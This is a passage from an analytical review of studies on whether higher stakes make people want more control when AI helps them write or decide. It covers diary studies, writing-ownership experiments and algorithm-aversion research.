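If higher stakes simply made people want less AI, they should value its help least in their most important messages. A diary study suggests otherwise. Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Self*, asked people to spend a week using AI tools on real messages to friends, family, colleagues and others. They wrote each message first, had the AI modify it, and recorded what they finally sent and how satisfied they were with the AI on a scale from 1 to 10. After discarding unusable entries, the researchers had 226, and sorted them by stakes and by whether the relationship was formal or informal:

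| | Formal relationship | Informal relationship |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 129 | 29 |
| Low stakes | 16 | 53 |

A message to a possible landlord about renting a flat counted as formal, and an attempt to restore trust in a friendship counted as high stakes. Average satisfaction was 7.4 for high-stakes messages and 6.5 for low-stakes ones.

When Fu and colleagues analysed stakes and relationship together, only the relationship had a significant effect. Satisfaction averaged 7.6 in formal relationships and 6.3 in informal ones. This weakens the evidence that participants preferred help when more depended on the message, although the abstract reports that they found the tools more beneficial in high-stakes communication.

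The effects of stakes and formality are hard to separate because, as the table shows, about 82% of the high-stakes messages were formal, against 23% of the low-stakes ones. People may have been happier with the AI in important messages largely because those messages went to recruiters and colleagues, for whom its stiff, polite style was suitable. The diaries came from only 14 people, and the researchers dropped one person's entries. A researcher, rather than the sender, also judged the stakes of each message. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes make AI help less welcome, but it doesn't establish that they make it more welcome.

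Low stakes make it safe to delegate a task to AI, but that alone doesn't make delegating worthwhile. W2 would hand an unimportant email almost entirely to the AI, but Fu and colleagues' participants saw little need for AI in casual messages to people they knew well. One explained that they just type and send such messages. In the cost model, *W* is then close to zero, so the AI can save almost no time.

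Participants disagreed most about important messages in close relationships, such as an apology to a friend. Some wanted ideas for what to say, and one now asked ChatGPT, instead of bothering friends, how to turn people down politely. Another said they would "literally hate" to receive a romantic rejection written with AI. Fu and colleagues concluded that people were open to consulting an AI in these situations, much as they would a friend, but resisted letting it write the reply.

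### Wanting more help and more control

An important message gives people more reason both to seek advice and to decide for themselves what to do with it. In the diary study, people wrote the original message and chose the final version, so they could welcome the AI's help without giving up much control. Two of the four analysts who stressed control in high-stakes communication were also among the four who praised AI for saving time.

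The cost model allows for both wishes if the AI checks the person's work instead of the other way round. Suppose the lettings manager writes the notice letter herself and then asks an AI to look for mistakes. Let *a* be the share of her serious errors that this removes, and *s* the cost of the check, including her time. The check pays when

*a·q·L* > *s*.

At her earlier error rate (*q* = 0.005), a check that removes half of her serious errors and costs $2 is worth doing when more than $800 is at stake. With $10,000 at stake, it prevents $25 in losses on average. Higher stakes therefore increase the value of the AI's help even when she writes every word. The same reasoning applies to the journalists, who liked the tool that commented on their pitches and disliked the one that drafted them.

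A larger survey also suggests that people distinguish how much work an AI does from how much authority it has. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks an AI agent might do, from finding recipes to suggesting a diagnosis. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. In written answers, people often wanted the AI to do much of a task while a human stayed involved, supervised or made the final decision.

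Respondents were more willing to automate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. This fits the idea that stakes matter, but a diagnosis also differs from a hotel booking in difficulty, privacy and other ways. People who wanted the AI to take more of a lead also tended to want more automation, so wanting a lot of help while keeping authority is common but not universal. As in the interviews, respondents were answering about imagined situations.

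Wan and Hwang's interviews show how people try to combine efficiency and control. At work, their participants let AI write or polish messages to avoid mistakes and sound professional. In quarrels with partners, friends or parents, they asked it to analyse what had happened and suggest an approach, then chose their own words. Wan and Hwang describe this as retaining agency.

That is only partly convincing. In a quarrel, whether to apologise usually matters more than how to phrase the apology. Someone who adopts an AI's account of why a partner is angry, and its advice on how to respond, still writes the sentences but has handed over much of the judgement. The novelist might accept that division in a book, but a scientist who keeps control of the ideas and delegates the prose would think it was the wrong way round. One of Wan and Hwang's participants sometimes felt that a partner might as well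 be "dating the AI".

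## Experiments on faster drafting and the feeling of ownership

Interviews can show that people expect to lose something when an AI writes for them, but not how much they lose or what they gain. Several experiments published in 2026 measure both, mostly by recording how hard people found the writing, how good the text was, and how much ownership people felt over it. Few report whether people finished sooner.

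The feeling of ownership is only a rough measure of control, since someone might feel that a wedding speech is theirs even if an AI wrote most of it.

Researchers already knew that AI drafting tends to reduce writers' feeling of ownership. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people who had ChatGPT write the content of an essay felt less ownership of it and less pride in it than people who wrote alone or wrote first. Dhillon and colleagues (2024) also found in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* that writers felt less ownership when the AI contributed too much. The newer experiments test which kinds of help reduce ownership and whether a better design can prevent this.

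### Less effort, but no time saved

In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people, recruited for having at least an undergraduate degree, each wrote three texts of 200 words or more. They wrote an email about a software partnership without help. For a project proposal, they could press a button and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would suggest the next sentence. For a cover letter, the button brought a suggestion from "Emma", the same model with instructions to act as a style and tone coach. The differences from the unaided email, on scales from 1 to 7, were these:

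| | Proposal with plain suggestions | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Effort (average of six ratings) | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Quality | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Share of the text from the AI | 31% | 28% |

The small drop in the quality of the cover letters could be due to chance. Calling the AI a coach also did little to increase the feeling of ownership.

People found writing easier with AI, but there is no sign that they wrote faster. On average, proposals took about five minutes longer than the email and cover letters about three minutes less, but the uncertainty was larger than either difference. This is a little surprising, because people made only about half as many edits when they had the AI. However, asking for a sentence, reading it and deciding whether to keep it also takes time. The page also suggested spending ten minutes on each text, which may have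 kept everyone to a similar pace.

*Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online training module, cites a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals. Those given a chat assistant that could write whole drafts took 40% less time than those without it, and graders scored their work 18% higher. A tool that offers one sentence at a time may lose most of that time saving, and in *Who Owns the Text?* people who used one still felt about a point less ownership of their writing.

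People didn't seem to mind much that some texts felt less like their own, and they were happier with those texts. Satisfaction averaged about 4.8 for the email, 5.4 for the proposal and 5.6 for the cover letter.

One weakness is that everybody wrote the email without AI and the other two texts with it. Some of the lost ownership could come from the kind of text, since an invented project proposal may be hard for anyone to care about. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against attributing the differences to the AI alone.

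The comparison of writing styles is cleaner because participants were assigned at random. Half supplied a sample of their earlier writing for the AI to imitate, and their feeling of ownership was 0.43 points higher on average. But that average includes the email, which everyone wrote without AI help. In the paper's more detailed analysis, the gain was about 0.86 points for cover letters and 0.34 for proposals, though the gain for proposals could be chance. Ownership of the cover letter was 1.23 points lower than ownership of the email without a style sample, and 0.47 points lower with one. So matching people's style removed more than half of the loss for a text in which they present themselves.

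People who got suggestions in their own style felt more ownership of the text, even though they accepted more suggestions and the AI's share of the text rose by about five percentage points. This is good if the aim is for people to feel comfortable with what they send, but less clearly good for control. Without a style sample, the AI sometimes added superlatives that didn't fit the rest of the letter, and the mismatch gave the writer a chance to notice them. An exaggerated claim in the applicant's own voice may be harder to spot.

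### Planning, drafting and revising

In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write a short argumentative essay and varied the stage at which AI helped. Every essay went through an outline, a draft and a revision. One group had no AI, one got AI suggestions for the outline, and one got AI suggestions for the revision. In the fourth group, the AI wrote the whole draft from each person's own outline.

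According to a summary of *From Planning to Revision*, any AI help lowered writers' feeling of ownership over their essays. Help with planning lowered it slightly, help with revising lowered it more, and an AI draft lowered it most, by about 1.65 points. In the same summary, essays written without AI averaged 5.69 on a nine-point quality scale, compared with 5.85 for those with planning help, 5.79 for those with revision help, and 7.27 for those that began as AI drafts.

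Nearly all of the improvement in quality therefore came from the kind of help that most reduced people's sense of ownership. People who received planning help kept most of their ownership, but many ignored the suggestions or found them redundant, and their essays were hardly better than those of people with no AI. Planning help may have preserved ownership mainly because it did so little. A better planning tool, with suggestions that people followed, might reduce their sense of ownership more.

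People who received an AI draft credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas, even though the outline was theirs. Gero and colleagues found that these people attributed significantly more of their ideas to the AI than those who had its help with planning. An outline leaves many choices open, such as which example to use or how one point leads to the next, and whoever writes the sentences has to make them. The scientists who told interviewers that they would keep the ideas and delegate the prose may therefore be delegating more of the ideas than they realize.

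Revising an AI draft did little to make the text the writer's own. *Write the bad first draft yourself* reports that people changed an AI draft more than other participants changed their own prose, but roughly nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences remained after editing.

Lee and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*) found a more encouraging result for people who write first. They gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management short writing tasks like those in their jobs. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes the three conditions. Some people wrote by hand, some copied and pasted the AI's output, and some wrote a draft by hand and then used the AI to refine it.

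Copying and pasting AI output reduced people's feeling of ownership by nearly 20%. It also reduced their confidence that they could do the task alone and their sense that the work was meaningful, by nearly 10% each. People who drafted first and then refined with AI gave answers much like those of people who had no AI.

Gero and colleagues found that even help with revision somewhat reduced writers' sense of ownership. Lee and colleagues found no such loss, but with only about 90 people in each condition, they could have missed a small one. Their participants were also writing about work they knew, which may make it easier to keep a sense of ownership than writing a set essay does. In both experiments, people who let the AI write the draft felt the least ownership.

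After the first task in Lee and colleagues' experiment, people who had pasted AI answers reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction than those who had written by hand. Everyone then did a second task by hand. This time, the people who had pasted were 21% less satisfied with the result than those who had written by hand both times, and their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed low. Penn State says this suggests that going back to manual work can't easily undo the harm. But the whole experiment lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so it may show only that people think less of their own prose right after seeing a polished AI answer. The researchers also told people to paste, and someone who chooses to do so because the task is trivial may feel no worse for it.

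In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 native English speakers had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay and could decide for themselves how to use a chatbot. Before each new request, they rated their confidence that they could finish the essay alone. Their confidence tended to fall as they went on, while their trust in the AI rose. Those who lost confidence were more likely to ask the AI to edit the essay directly, and they ended up with less authorship of it. Those whose confidence dipped and then recovered asked for feedback more often.

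Park and colleagues didn't assign people to ask for either feedback or a rewrite, so their study doesn't show that asking for feedback protects a writer's confidence. A writer whose essay is going badly has more reason to ask for a rewrite, so the low confidence may have come before the request.

The order of work also mattered to participants in *PeerPen* (2026), which tested a tool for people who give mental health support online. One felt surest that a reply was their own when they wrote it first and then had the AI strengthen it. Another felt they had mostly been cleaning up the AI's text, and thought it would have worked better for the AI to clean up theirs.

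### Whether lost ownership does any harm

A few experiments suggest that feeling ownership of their writing affects what people do afterwards. If the feeling were only pleasant, many people would happily give it up for an essay that scores a point and a half higher.

*Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment from *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi and colleagues, 2026). People reflected on their lives, then either wrote their own personal goals or retyped goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were much better on paper. Two weeks later, 72.8% of people who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of people given the AI's goals. Differences in feelings of ownership explained about a third of the effect.

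Goals are a special case because the person who writes them also has to carry them out. By contrast, a tenant has to leave by the date in a notice letter whether or not the lettings manager feels attached to the wording.

Responsibility is more relevant to her. In *Delegated Minds* (2026), 138 people did a writing task by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less in control, had invested less of themselves and felt they knew the text less well. They also felt less ownership of the text and less responsibility for it. If people who feel less responsible also check less carefully, a loss of ownership would lower the catch rate, and the cost model would have to treat it as more than a matter of taste. The link between responsibility and checking seems plausible, but the experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how many errors they caught.

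### Suggestions in the form of questions

An AI can also help without writing any of the text. *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu et al., 2026) compared two kinds of unrequested suggestion for people outlining a story. One kind continued the plot with a sentence that the writer could add with a click. The other asked a question or suggested a possibility, which the writer could "like" but not paste. Fifteen writers spent 45 minutes with each kind. Another fifteen people, hidden from the writers, watched them by webcam and chose which of an AI model's suggestions to send and when.

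When the AI gave writers questions, they felt more autonomy and ownership, but they also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. When it gave them ready-made sentences, they thought the AI had contributed more. One writer said that this mode "saves brainpower".

Yin and colleagues argue that inspiration can soften it. Across the 30 sessions, writers who thought the AI had contributed more generally felt less autonomy, but some reported plenty of both. To explain these cases, the researchers calculated a ratio for each session:

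inspiration = creativity gain ÷ AI contribution.

The creativity gain measures how much the mix of words in the outline changed after each suggestion. The AI contribution measures how closely the writer's next passage resembled the suggestion. A high ratio of creativity gain to AI contribution means that the writer produced a lot of new material without copying much. In sessions with a high ratio, writers tended to report both high autonomy and a large contribution from the AI.

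Interviews with the writers fit this. One thought ownership lay mainly in the idea, which they felt was intact even where the AI had completed some of the text. Another found that a good suggestion led them to further ideas of their own.

The evidence is thin, though. New words don't always express new ideas, and a writer who was having a good day might have written more, felt freer and thought better of the AI. With 15 writers, that is hard to rule out. Still, it is sensible to distinguish suggestions that give writers a thought to develop from those that develop it for them.

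In the passage after a suggestion, the writers typed about 1.2 times as fast as their average, and Yin and colleagues infer that suggestions help people get unstuck. Eight of the 15 writers said the same. But the hidden helpers watched for frowns and long pauses, and a writer who has just been stuck will often speed up with or without help. No one wrote an outline without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much time the suggestions saved.

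### What people choose after trying it

In most of these experiments, participants worked in an assigned way and reported how it felt. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* also asked its 81 participants what they would do in future. They picked kinds of writing in which personal style can matter a great deal, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of the texts without AI. For the others, they listed the details to include, received an AI draft of about 150 words and edited it for at least two minutes.

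The edited texts stayed closer to the AI's style than to the participants' own, and they resembled other people's edited texts more than the same person's unaided writing. But participants rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and said they would prefer to use this method for personal writing in future. Their main objection was that the AI's drafts weren't original enough.

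The novelist who wanted to keep control over individual sentences would presumably disagree. But most people may care less about their sentences than the writers who volunteer for interviews. People may also object to AI drafts in principle but mind them less once they have tried one.

The preference is less informative than it looks. To protect people's privacy, the researchers asked them to invent details, so nobody was going to read the vows aloud to someone they loved. And if people can't tell how much of the AI's style remains, their preference rests partly on a mistake. Whether the mistake matters depends on the reader, since a spouse who knows the writer's voice well might notice traces of the AI's style that the writer missed.

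### Designs that cost time and designs that don't

Most ways of raising ownership in these experiments get people to write more themselves, which takes time. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* is one of the few papers to measure the extra time directly. It compared people whose use of AI was limited with people who could use it freely. The limited group spent 48.2 minutes drafting and wrote 78% of the text themselves, while the other group spent 39.6 minutes and wrote 56%.

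The limits added 8.6 minutes, about a fifth, to drafting time and raised the person's own share by 22 percentage points. The actual increase in time may be smaller, since the figures cover only active drafting and people with free use of the AI sent it nearly twice as many prompts.

Some designs get people to write more by making the AI less convenient. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several such obstacles, and requiring people to write the text themselves was among those that raised the feeling of ownership most. One participant said of a version that locked the chatbot behind a timer, "I just wrote it myself." This worked, but it is hard to call it a better way to use AI, because the participant could have got the same result by not using the chatbot.

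A less crude approach is to have people draft first and then use the AI to revise, as Lee and colleagues did. This probably gives up much of the time an AI draft would save, although neither Penn State nor the training module reports how long anyone took. Asking questions, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment, takes mental effort instead. In both cases the person benefits from the extra time or effort, because they have to work out what they think.

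People can also gain control by writing detailed instructions, but they don't seem to like doing so. In *Choice over Control* (2023), Dang and colleagues found that people preferred choosing among an AI's suggestions to writing instructions for it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants, however, had complained that choosing gave them too little control.

Only a few designs did better on both counts. In Ding and colleagues' headline-writing experiment, picking keywords before choosing a headline gave people some control and was still much faster than writing unaided. In *Who Owns the Text?*, AI suggestions based on a sample of the writer's style increased the feeling of ownership without adding to the effort. Both designs let people influence the AI's text without much extra typing. But keywords change what a headline is about, while a style sample mainly changes how a suggestion sounds,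 so keywords are the better example of a gain in control, even though the style sample did more for the feeling of ownership, which people clearly value.

As far as these experiments show, neither design made people feel as much ownership as they do when they write alone. The style sample came closest, for cover letters. It gave people a stronger feeling of ownership than ordinary AI suggestions did.

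### The same stakes for everyone

None of the main experiments varied the stakes of the writing, though some paid extra for good work. In *Who Owns the Text?*, people could earn $5 or $10 on top of a base payment of $8 if their writing scored well, and Park and colleagues doubled the pay for the top tenth of essays. But everyone in each experiment had the same offer, so there was no comparison group with less to lose. Gero and colleagues report as a limitation that their essay had "no clear stakes", in a passage quoted in the training module.

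The smaller loss of ownership for cover letters in *Who Owns the Text?* can't be attributed to the importance of the task. A cover letter seems more important than an email about a software partnership, but the participants were applying for a job at an invented company, and the AI help also differed between the two tasks.

These experiments therefore measure how much less ownership people feel when they use AI for tasks with little at risk. They can't show whether that loss would matter more or less to people if the stakes were higher. Someone applying for a job they badly want might care more about having a better letter than about whether it feels like their own. Or they might insist on writing it themselves, because an interviewer could ask about any line of it.

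## Experiments that change how much depends on a decision

To learn whether higher stakes make people want more control, researchers have to change the stakes and keep everything else the same. A few economists and psychologists have tried this, mostly in studies of algorithm aversion, which is people's tendency to choose a human over an algorithm even when they know the algorithm performs better. Participants choose between a program and an expert, or between a program and their own judgement, and don't write anything. But their choices often affect what they earn, so the results show behaviour as well as opinions.

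The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people often avoided a statistical model after seeing it make forecasts, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. These findings are a reason to expect some distrust of algorithms, but they don't show whether the distrust grows when more depends on the result.

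### Recipes, driving and MRI scans

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that offered a service. Each student saw only one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide it. For every service, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%.

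Students got €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided whether it did. Seven of the ten cards won if the student had chosen the algorithm, and six if the student had chosen the expert. Choosing the expert therefore cost €0.40 on average, whichever service the student had seen.

Before choosing, the students rated the gravity of the decision from 0 to 10:

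| Service | Average gravity | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

For the three services where failure would be most serious, 49% of people chose the expert, compared with 29% for the other three (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought people would concentrate harder on a serious decision, notice that the algorithm's 70% was higher than the expert's 60%, and choose the algorithm. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoided the better option most often where a failure would do the most harm.

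However, an MRI scan differs from a recipe in many ways besides how much is at stake. Reading a scan is more complex, and students have less everyday experience of it. Decisions about someone's health or freedom also raise moral questions that a weather forecast doesn't. The students may also not have believed the success rates. Most people would expect a computer to be good at forecasting the weather, but a human driver who fails on 40% of journeys is hard to imagine. A student who didn't believe that figure might have chosen the human driver for that reason.

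Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the division into more and less serious services gave a significant difference. The next strongest difference was between services that algorithms already often perform and those where they are less established (p = 0.056). But dating and weather forecasting were in both the established group and the less serious group, so the two explanations overlap too much to separate with only six services.

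In the same paper, Filiz and colleagues listed many of these problems as limitations but argued that they didn't affect the core result. A further analysis ignored which service each student saw and used only the student's own rating of gravity. Each extra point on the scale lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. This analysis doesn't solve the problem, because the students who gave high ratings had mostly read about scans, driving or criminal files, so the ratings would also reflect any other difference between the services.

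### One decision with two sets of consequences

Three years later, in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) called this overlap a "major weakness" of the earlier study and ran an experiment to fix it. They asked 150 students to imagine helping to manage a large company that faced a complex decision. The company would follow the advice of either a highly respected management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or a specialised computer program, which was right 70% of the time.

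The two groups of students differed only in the consequences they read about. Half read that the decision would barely change the company's turnover and profit, while the other half read that a bad decision would reduce both dramatically and might end the company. Everyone had to answer a question about the consequences before choosing, so few could have missed them.

The table shows how many people chose the consultant. The first two rows come from the paper, and the third is the difference between them.

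| | Little at stake | Company's survival at stake |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 students | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| 51 other students | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |

For all the students together, the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). That p-value is for a difference in either direction, but Filiz and colleagues had predicted the direction, and a test of their prediction alone would give about 0.028. This is decent evidence that the stakes mattered, but the effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 27 percentage points.

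The effect looks much stronger among business students (p = 0.008), and Filiz and colleagues reject the null hypothesis after reporting that figure. But their hypothesis was about students in general, and the other 51 students were slightly less likely to choose the consultant when the stakes were higher. A reversal of that size in so small a group could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that engineers, who made up most of the group, trust programs more under pressure. Still, the experiment doesn't support the effect outside business students.

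Filiz and colleagues suggest that business students may be more familiar with this kind of decision. Or the students may have learned that following a respected consultant helps protect a manager from blame. If the decision goes badly, the manager can at least say that the company took the best advice available, and that excuse is more useful when the company might collapse. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

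The students themselves had the same amount at stake in both versions. They earned €1 if the advice succeeded and nothing if it failed, so choosing the consultant cost them ten cents on average. Filiz and colleagues explain that each student saw only one version and so would not have noticed if others could earn more. They suggest that a later experiment could show everyone both decisions and pay more for the serious one. The results so far describe how students choose for an imaginary company. People with their own savings at stake might look more closely at the percentages, or might prefer a human even more strongly.

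Even when the company's survival was at stake, 69% of the students chose the program.

### Other studies of stakes

Earlier studies disagree about whether stakes matter. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) report that consumers seem less willing to rely on algorithms for more consequential tasks. They were mainly interested in whether a task seems objective (dependent on measurable facts) or subjective (dependent on opinion and intuition).

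In one experiment, people saw advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. Bad financial advice can cost someone their savings, so a simple aversion to algorithms at high stakes would not predict the smaller gap for financial advice.

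In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues described the same task, predicting a stock index, in two ways. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 on their scale when they said prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they said prices depend on feelings and intuition. The difference almost disappeared among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. If a few sentences about one task can change people's reliance this much, the differences between a recipe and a criminal file could easily have produced part of the 2023 result.

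For dating, too, the results differ between the two sets of experiments. Castelo and colleagues' consumers strongly preferred a human adviser, while only a quarter of Filiz and colleagues' students did. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded more often and were choosing on behalf of customers, whereas the people clicking on advertisements saw no success rates and were presumably choosing for themselves. Either difference might explain why the results differ.

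Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) gave participants vignettes, short descriptions of imagined events, in which an algorithm made a mistake such as wrongly denying someone a loan or a job contract. According to Filiz and colleagues, the researchers varied how serious the consequences were, and this didn't change how strongly participants demanded an improvement to the algorithm.

This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Someone can demand that a company fix a faulty algorithm, however much harm its mistake caused, and still want a human to make the most serious decisions. Demanding a repair after a mistake is also different from choosing who should decide. Filiz and colleagues add that participants in these earlier studies couldn't clearly see that the algorithm was more reliable, and earned nothing extra for choosing well.

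In a European survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh (2019), people were less willing to use algorithms to diagnose diseases or select job applicants than to check spelling or find the best route. This agrees with the common-sense view, but the survey has the same weakness as the 2023 experiment. Almost everyone has used a spelling checker and seen that it works, so the difference may reflect experience as well as stakes.

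Together, these studies make it fairly likely that high stakes increase some people's preference for a human over a machine. The effect is probably smaller than the six-service experiment suggests, and the kind of task may matter more than the stakes.

### Wanting a human and wanting to decide

Choosing the management consultant gave a student no more control over the decision than choosing the machine, because the company would follow the advice either way. Filiz and colleagues therefore measured a preference for a human over a machine, whereas the writers and analysts in the interview studies mostly wanted to do or decide part of the work themselves.

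People can want to keep AI out of a task without wanting to do it themselves, or want to do it themselves without objecting to AI in particular. A patient may refuse to let a program read a scan but happily leave it to a doctor. A novelist who wants to write her own book may reject a human ghostwriter just as firmly as an AI one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, suggests on this basis that some of the apparent dislike of machines may be a preference for one's own judgement.

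The clearest evidence for this comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants had to forecast how well American high school students had done on a maths test, and could use another source's forecasts in place of their own. For some, the source was a statistical model. For others, it was a person who had taken part earlier and was not an expert. All the participants learned that the source was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could adjust its forecasts by up to five percentiles, and others had to take them as they were:

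| Share who chose to use the forecasts | No adjustment | Adjustment of up to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 21% | 41% |
| A statistical model's | 46% | 69% |

People preferred the model to the other person, so they had no general aversion to machines. But permission to adjust the forecasts increased use of both kinds by similar amounts, 20 and 23 percentage points. People seem to have wanted some control over the forecast, whether it came from a model or a person.

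### How little control is enough

People wanted surprisingly little control over the model's forecasts. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% of those who couldn't change the forecasts chose to use the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Among those who could completely overrule ten of the twenty forecasts, 73% chose it.

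A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change anything, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% with a limit of ten percentiles, 71% with a limit of five, and 68% with a limit of two. People with a limit of ten moved the forecasts by an average of only 5.0 percentiles, and those with a limit of two moved them by 1.3.

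Most people who adjust a good model gain little accuracy or lose some. In the second round of a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose how to make their forecasts. Average errors were 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model alone, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to ten percentiles, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Differences between the people who chose each method could explain part of these gaps. But in the first round, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and people who could adjust freely still did worse than those who had to accept the model's forecasts.

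Allowing small adjustments can therefore improve results overall, since they do much less harm than ignoring the model. It may also make people more willing to rely on the model unchanged. Of the participants who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had never been able to adjust it. However, Dietvorst and colleagues note that the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback to show how bad those forecasts might be.

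For consequential work, this finding is a little worrying as well as useful. Being able to adjust the model's forecasts by two percentiles made people comfortable with them, but gave them almost no power to correct a large mistake, since the model is off by 17.5. That is fine in a forecasting contest with small prizes, because the model is better than its users anyway. A drafting tool that let the lettings manager change the greeting of a notice letter might likewise make her feel involved without helping her catch a wrong date.

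In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants could win at most $5 for accuracy in the laboratory and 50 cents in the first online study. More people accepted an unchangeable model in the online study, but this may not be due to the lower stakes. The researchers didn't set out to vary the stakes, and the two studies recruited very different people.

### The price people put on deciding for themselves

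*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) found that bigger stakes raise the value people place on making a decision themselves. The study examined whether people value the right to decide for its own sake. This is hard to measure because someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect the other person to do a poor job, or may dislike the risk.

Their experiment avoids this problem by using two parts. In the first, one participant, the principal, holds the right to decide on a project and can pass that right to another, the agent. Whoever decides picks one of two versions of the project and an effort level. More effort costs more but raises the chance of success. The two participants may prefer different versions, so a principal who passes on the decision may get the version they like less.

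The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision. If the agent has chosen at least that much effort, the agent decides. Otherwise, the principal's own choices stand. At exactly that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it.

Each of these options amounts to a lottery, with known prizes and a known chance of winning. In the second part of the experiment, the principal puts a value on both lotteries, with no mention of projects, agents or delegation. If she cared only about the money and the risk, she would value them equally, since she was indifferent between them before. If she also likes to decide, then at the point of indifference

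value of the lottery when she decides + value of deciding = value of the lottery when the agent decides.

On average, people valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the ones in which they had kept control. Someone with a gamble worth $10 would have given up the decision only when the agent's version was worth about $11.67. Most participants put a positive value on deciding, and the pattern held across ten versions of the game. That value also rose in step with the stakes.

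Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* used a different two-stage experiment and also found that the value of deciding depends on the size of the stakes, as well as on risk and on whether people face gains or losses. Bartling and colleagues mention the 1998 plan to merge Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which would have been the biggest merger in history. The companies' top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what, and the companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. This is only an anecdote, and the executives may have had money in mind as well as power.

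The agents in Bartling and colleagues' experiment were people, so the premium might be larger or smaller when the alternative is to leave the decision to an AI. But the participants played for their own money, so the experiment is better evidence about stakes than one in which people choose for an imaginary company.

It doesn't follow that people will always keep more control as the stakes rise, because the price of control may rise too. Suppose the lettings manager values deciding for herself at a fraction *v* of what is at stake, *S*. If keeping control costs her a fixed amount of time, worth *T*, she should keep it when

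*v·S* > *T*.

If *v* is 2% and the extra work costs $60 (both invented numbers), she should do the work herself once more than $3,000 is at stake, even if the AI's letter would be just as accurate. The cost model of checking leaves out this reason for wanting more control over important letters.

Now suppose that keeping control takes no extra time but lowers the probability of success by *d*, because her judgement is worse than the AI's. The expected loss is *d·S*, so she should keep control only if *v* > *d*. The stakes cancel out, so someone who would give up the decision when $100 is at stake should also give it up when $10,000 is.

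### When the shift is a mistake

For Filiz and colleagues, every student who chose the human expert made a mistake. On the figures they gave, this is right, even for someone who cares about the imaginary company and not about the payment. The decision can only succeed or fail. If *G* is the value of a success and *B* the value of a failure, choosing the program over the consultant gains

(0.7*G* + 0.3*B*) − (0.6*G* + 0.4*B*) = 0.1·(*G* − *B*).

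The program's expected advantage over the consultant is positive whenever success is better than failure, and it grows as the stakes rise. Caution isn't a reason to choose the consultant, because the program is also less likely to produce the bad result. If 100 companies staked their survival on such a decision, about 40 would get bad advice with consultants and about 30 with the program.

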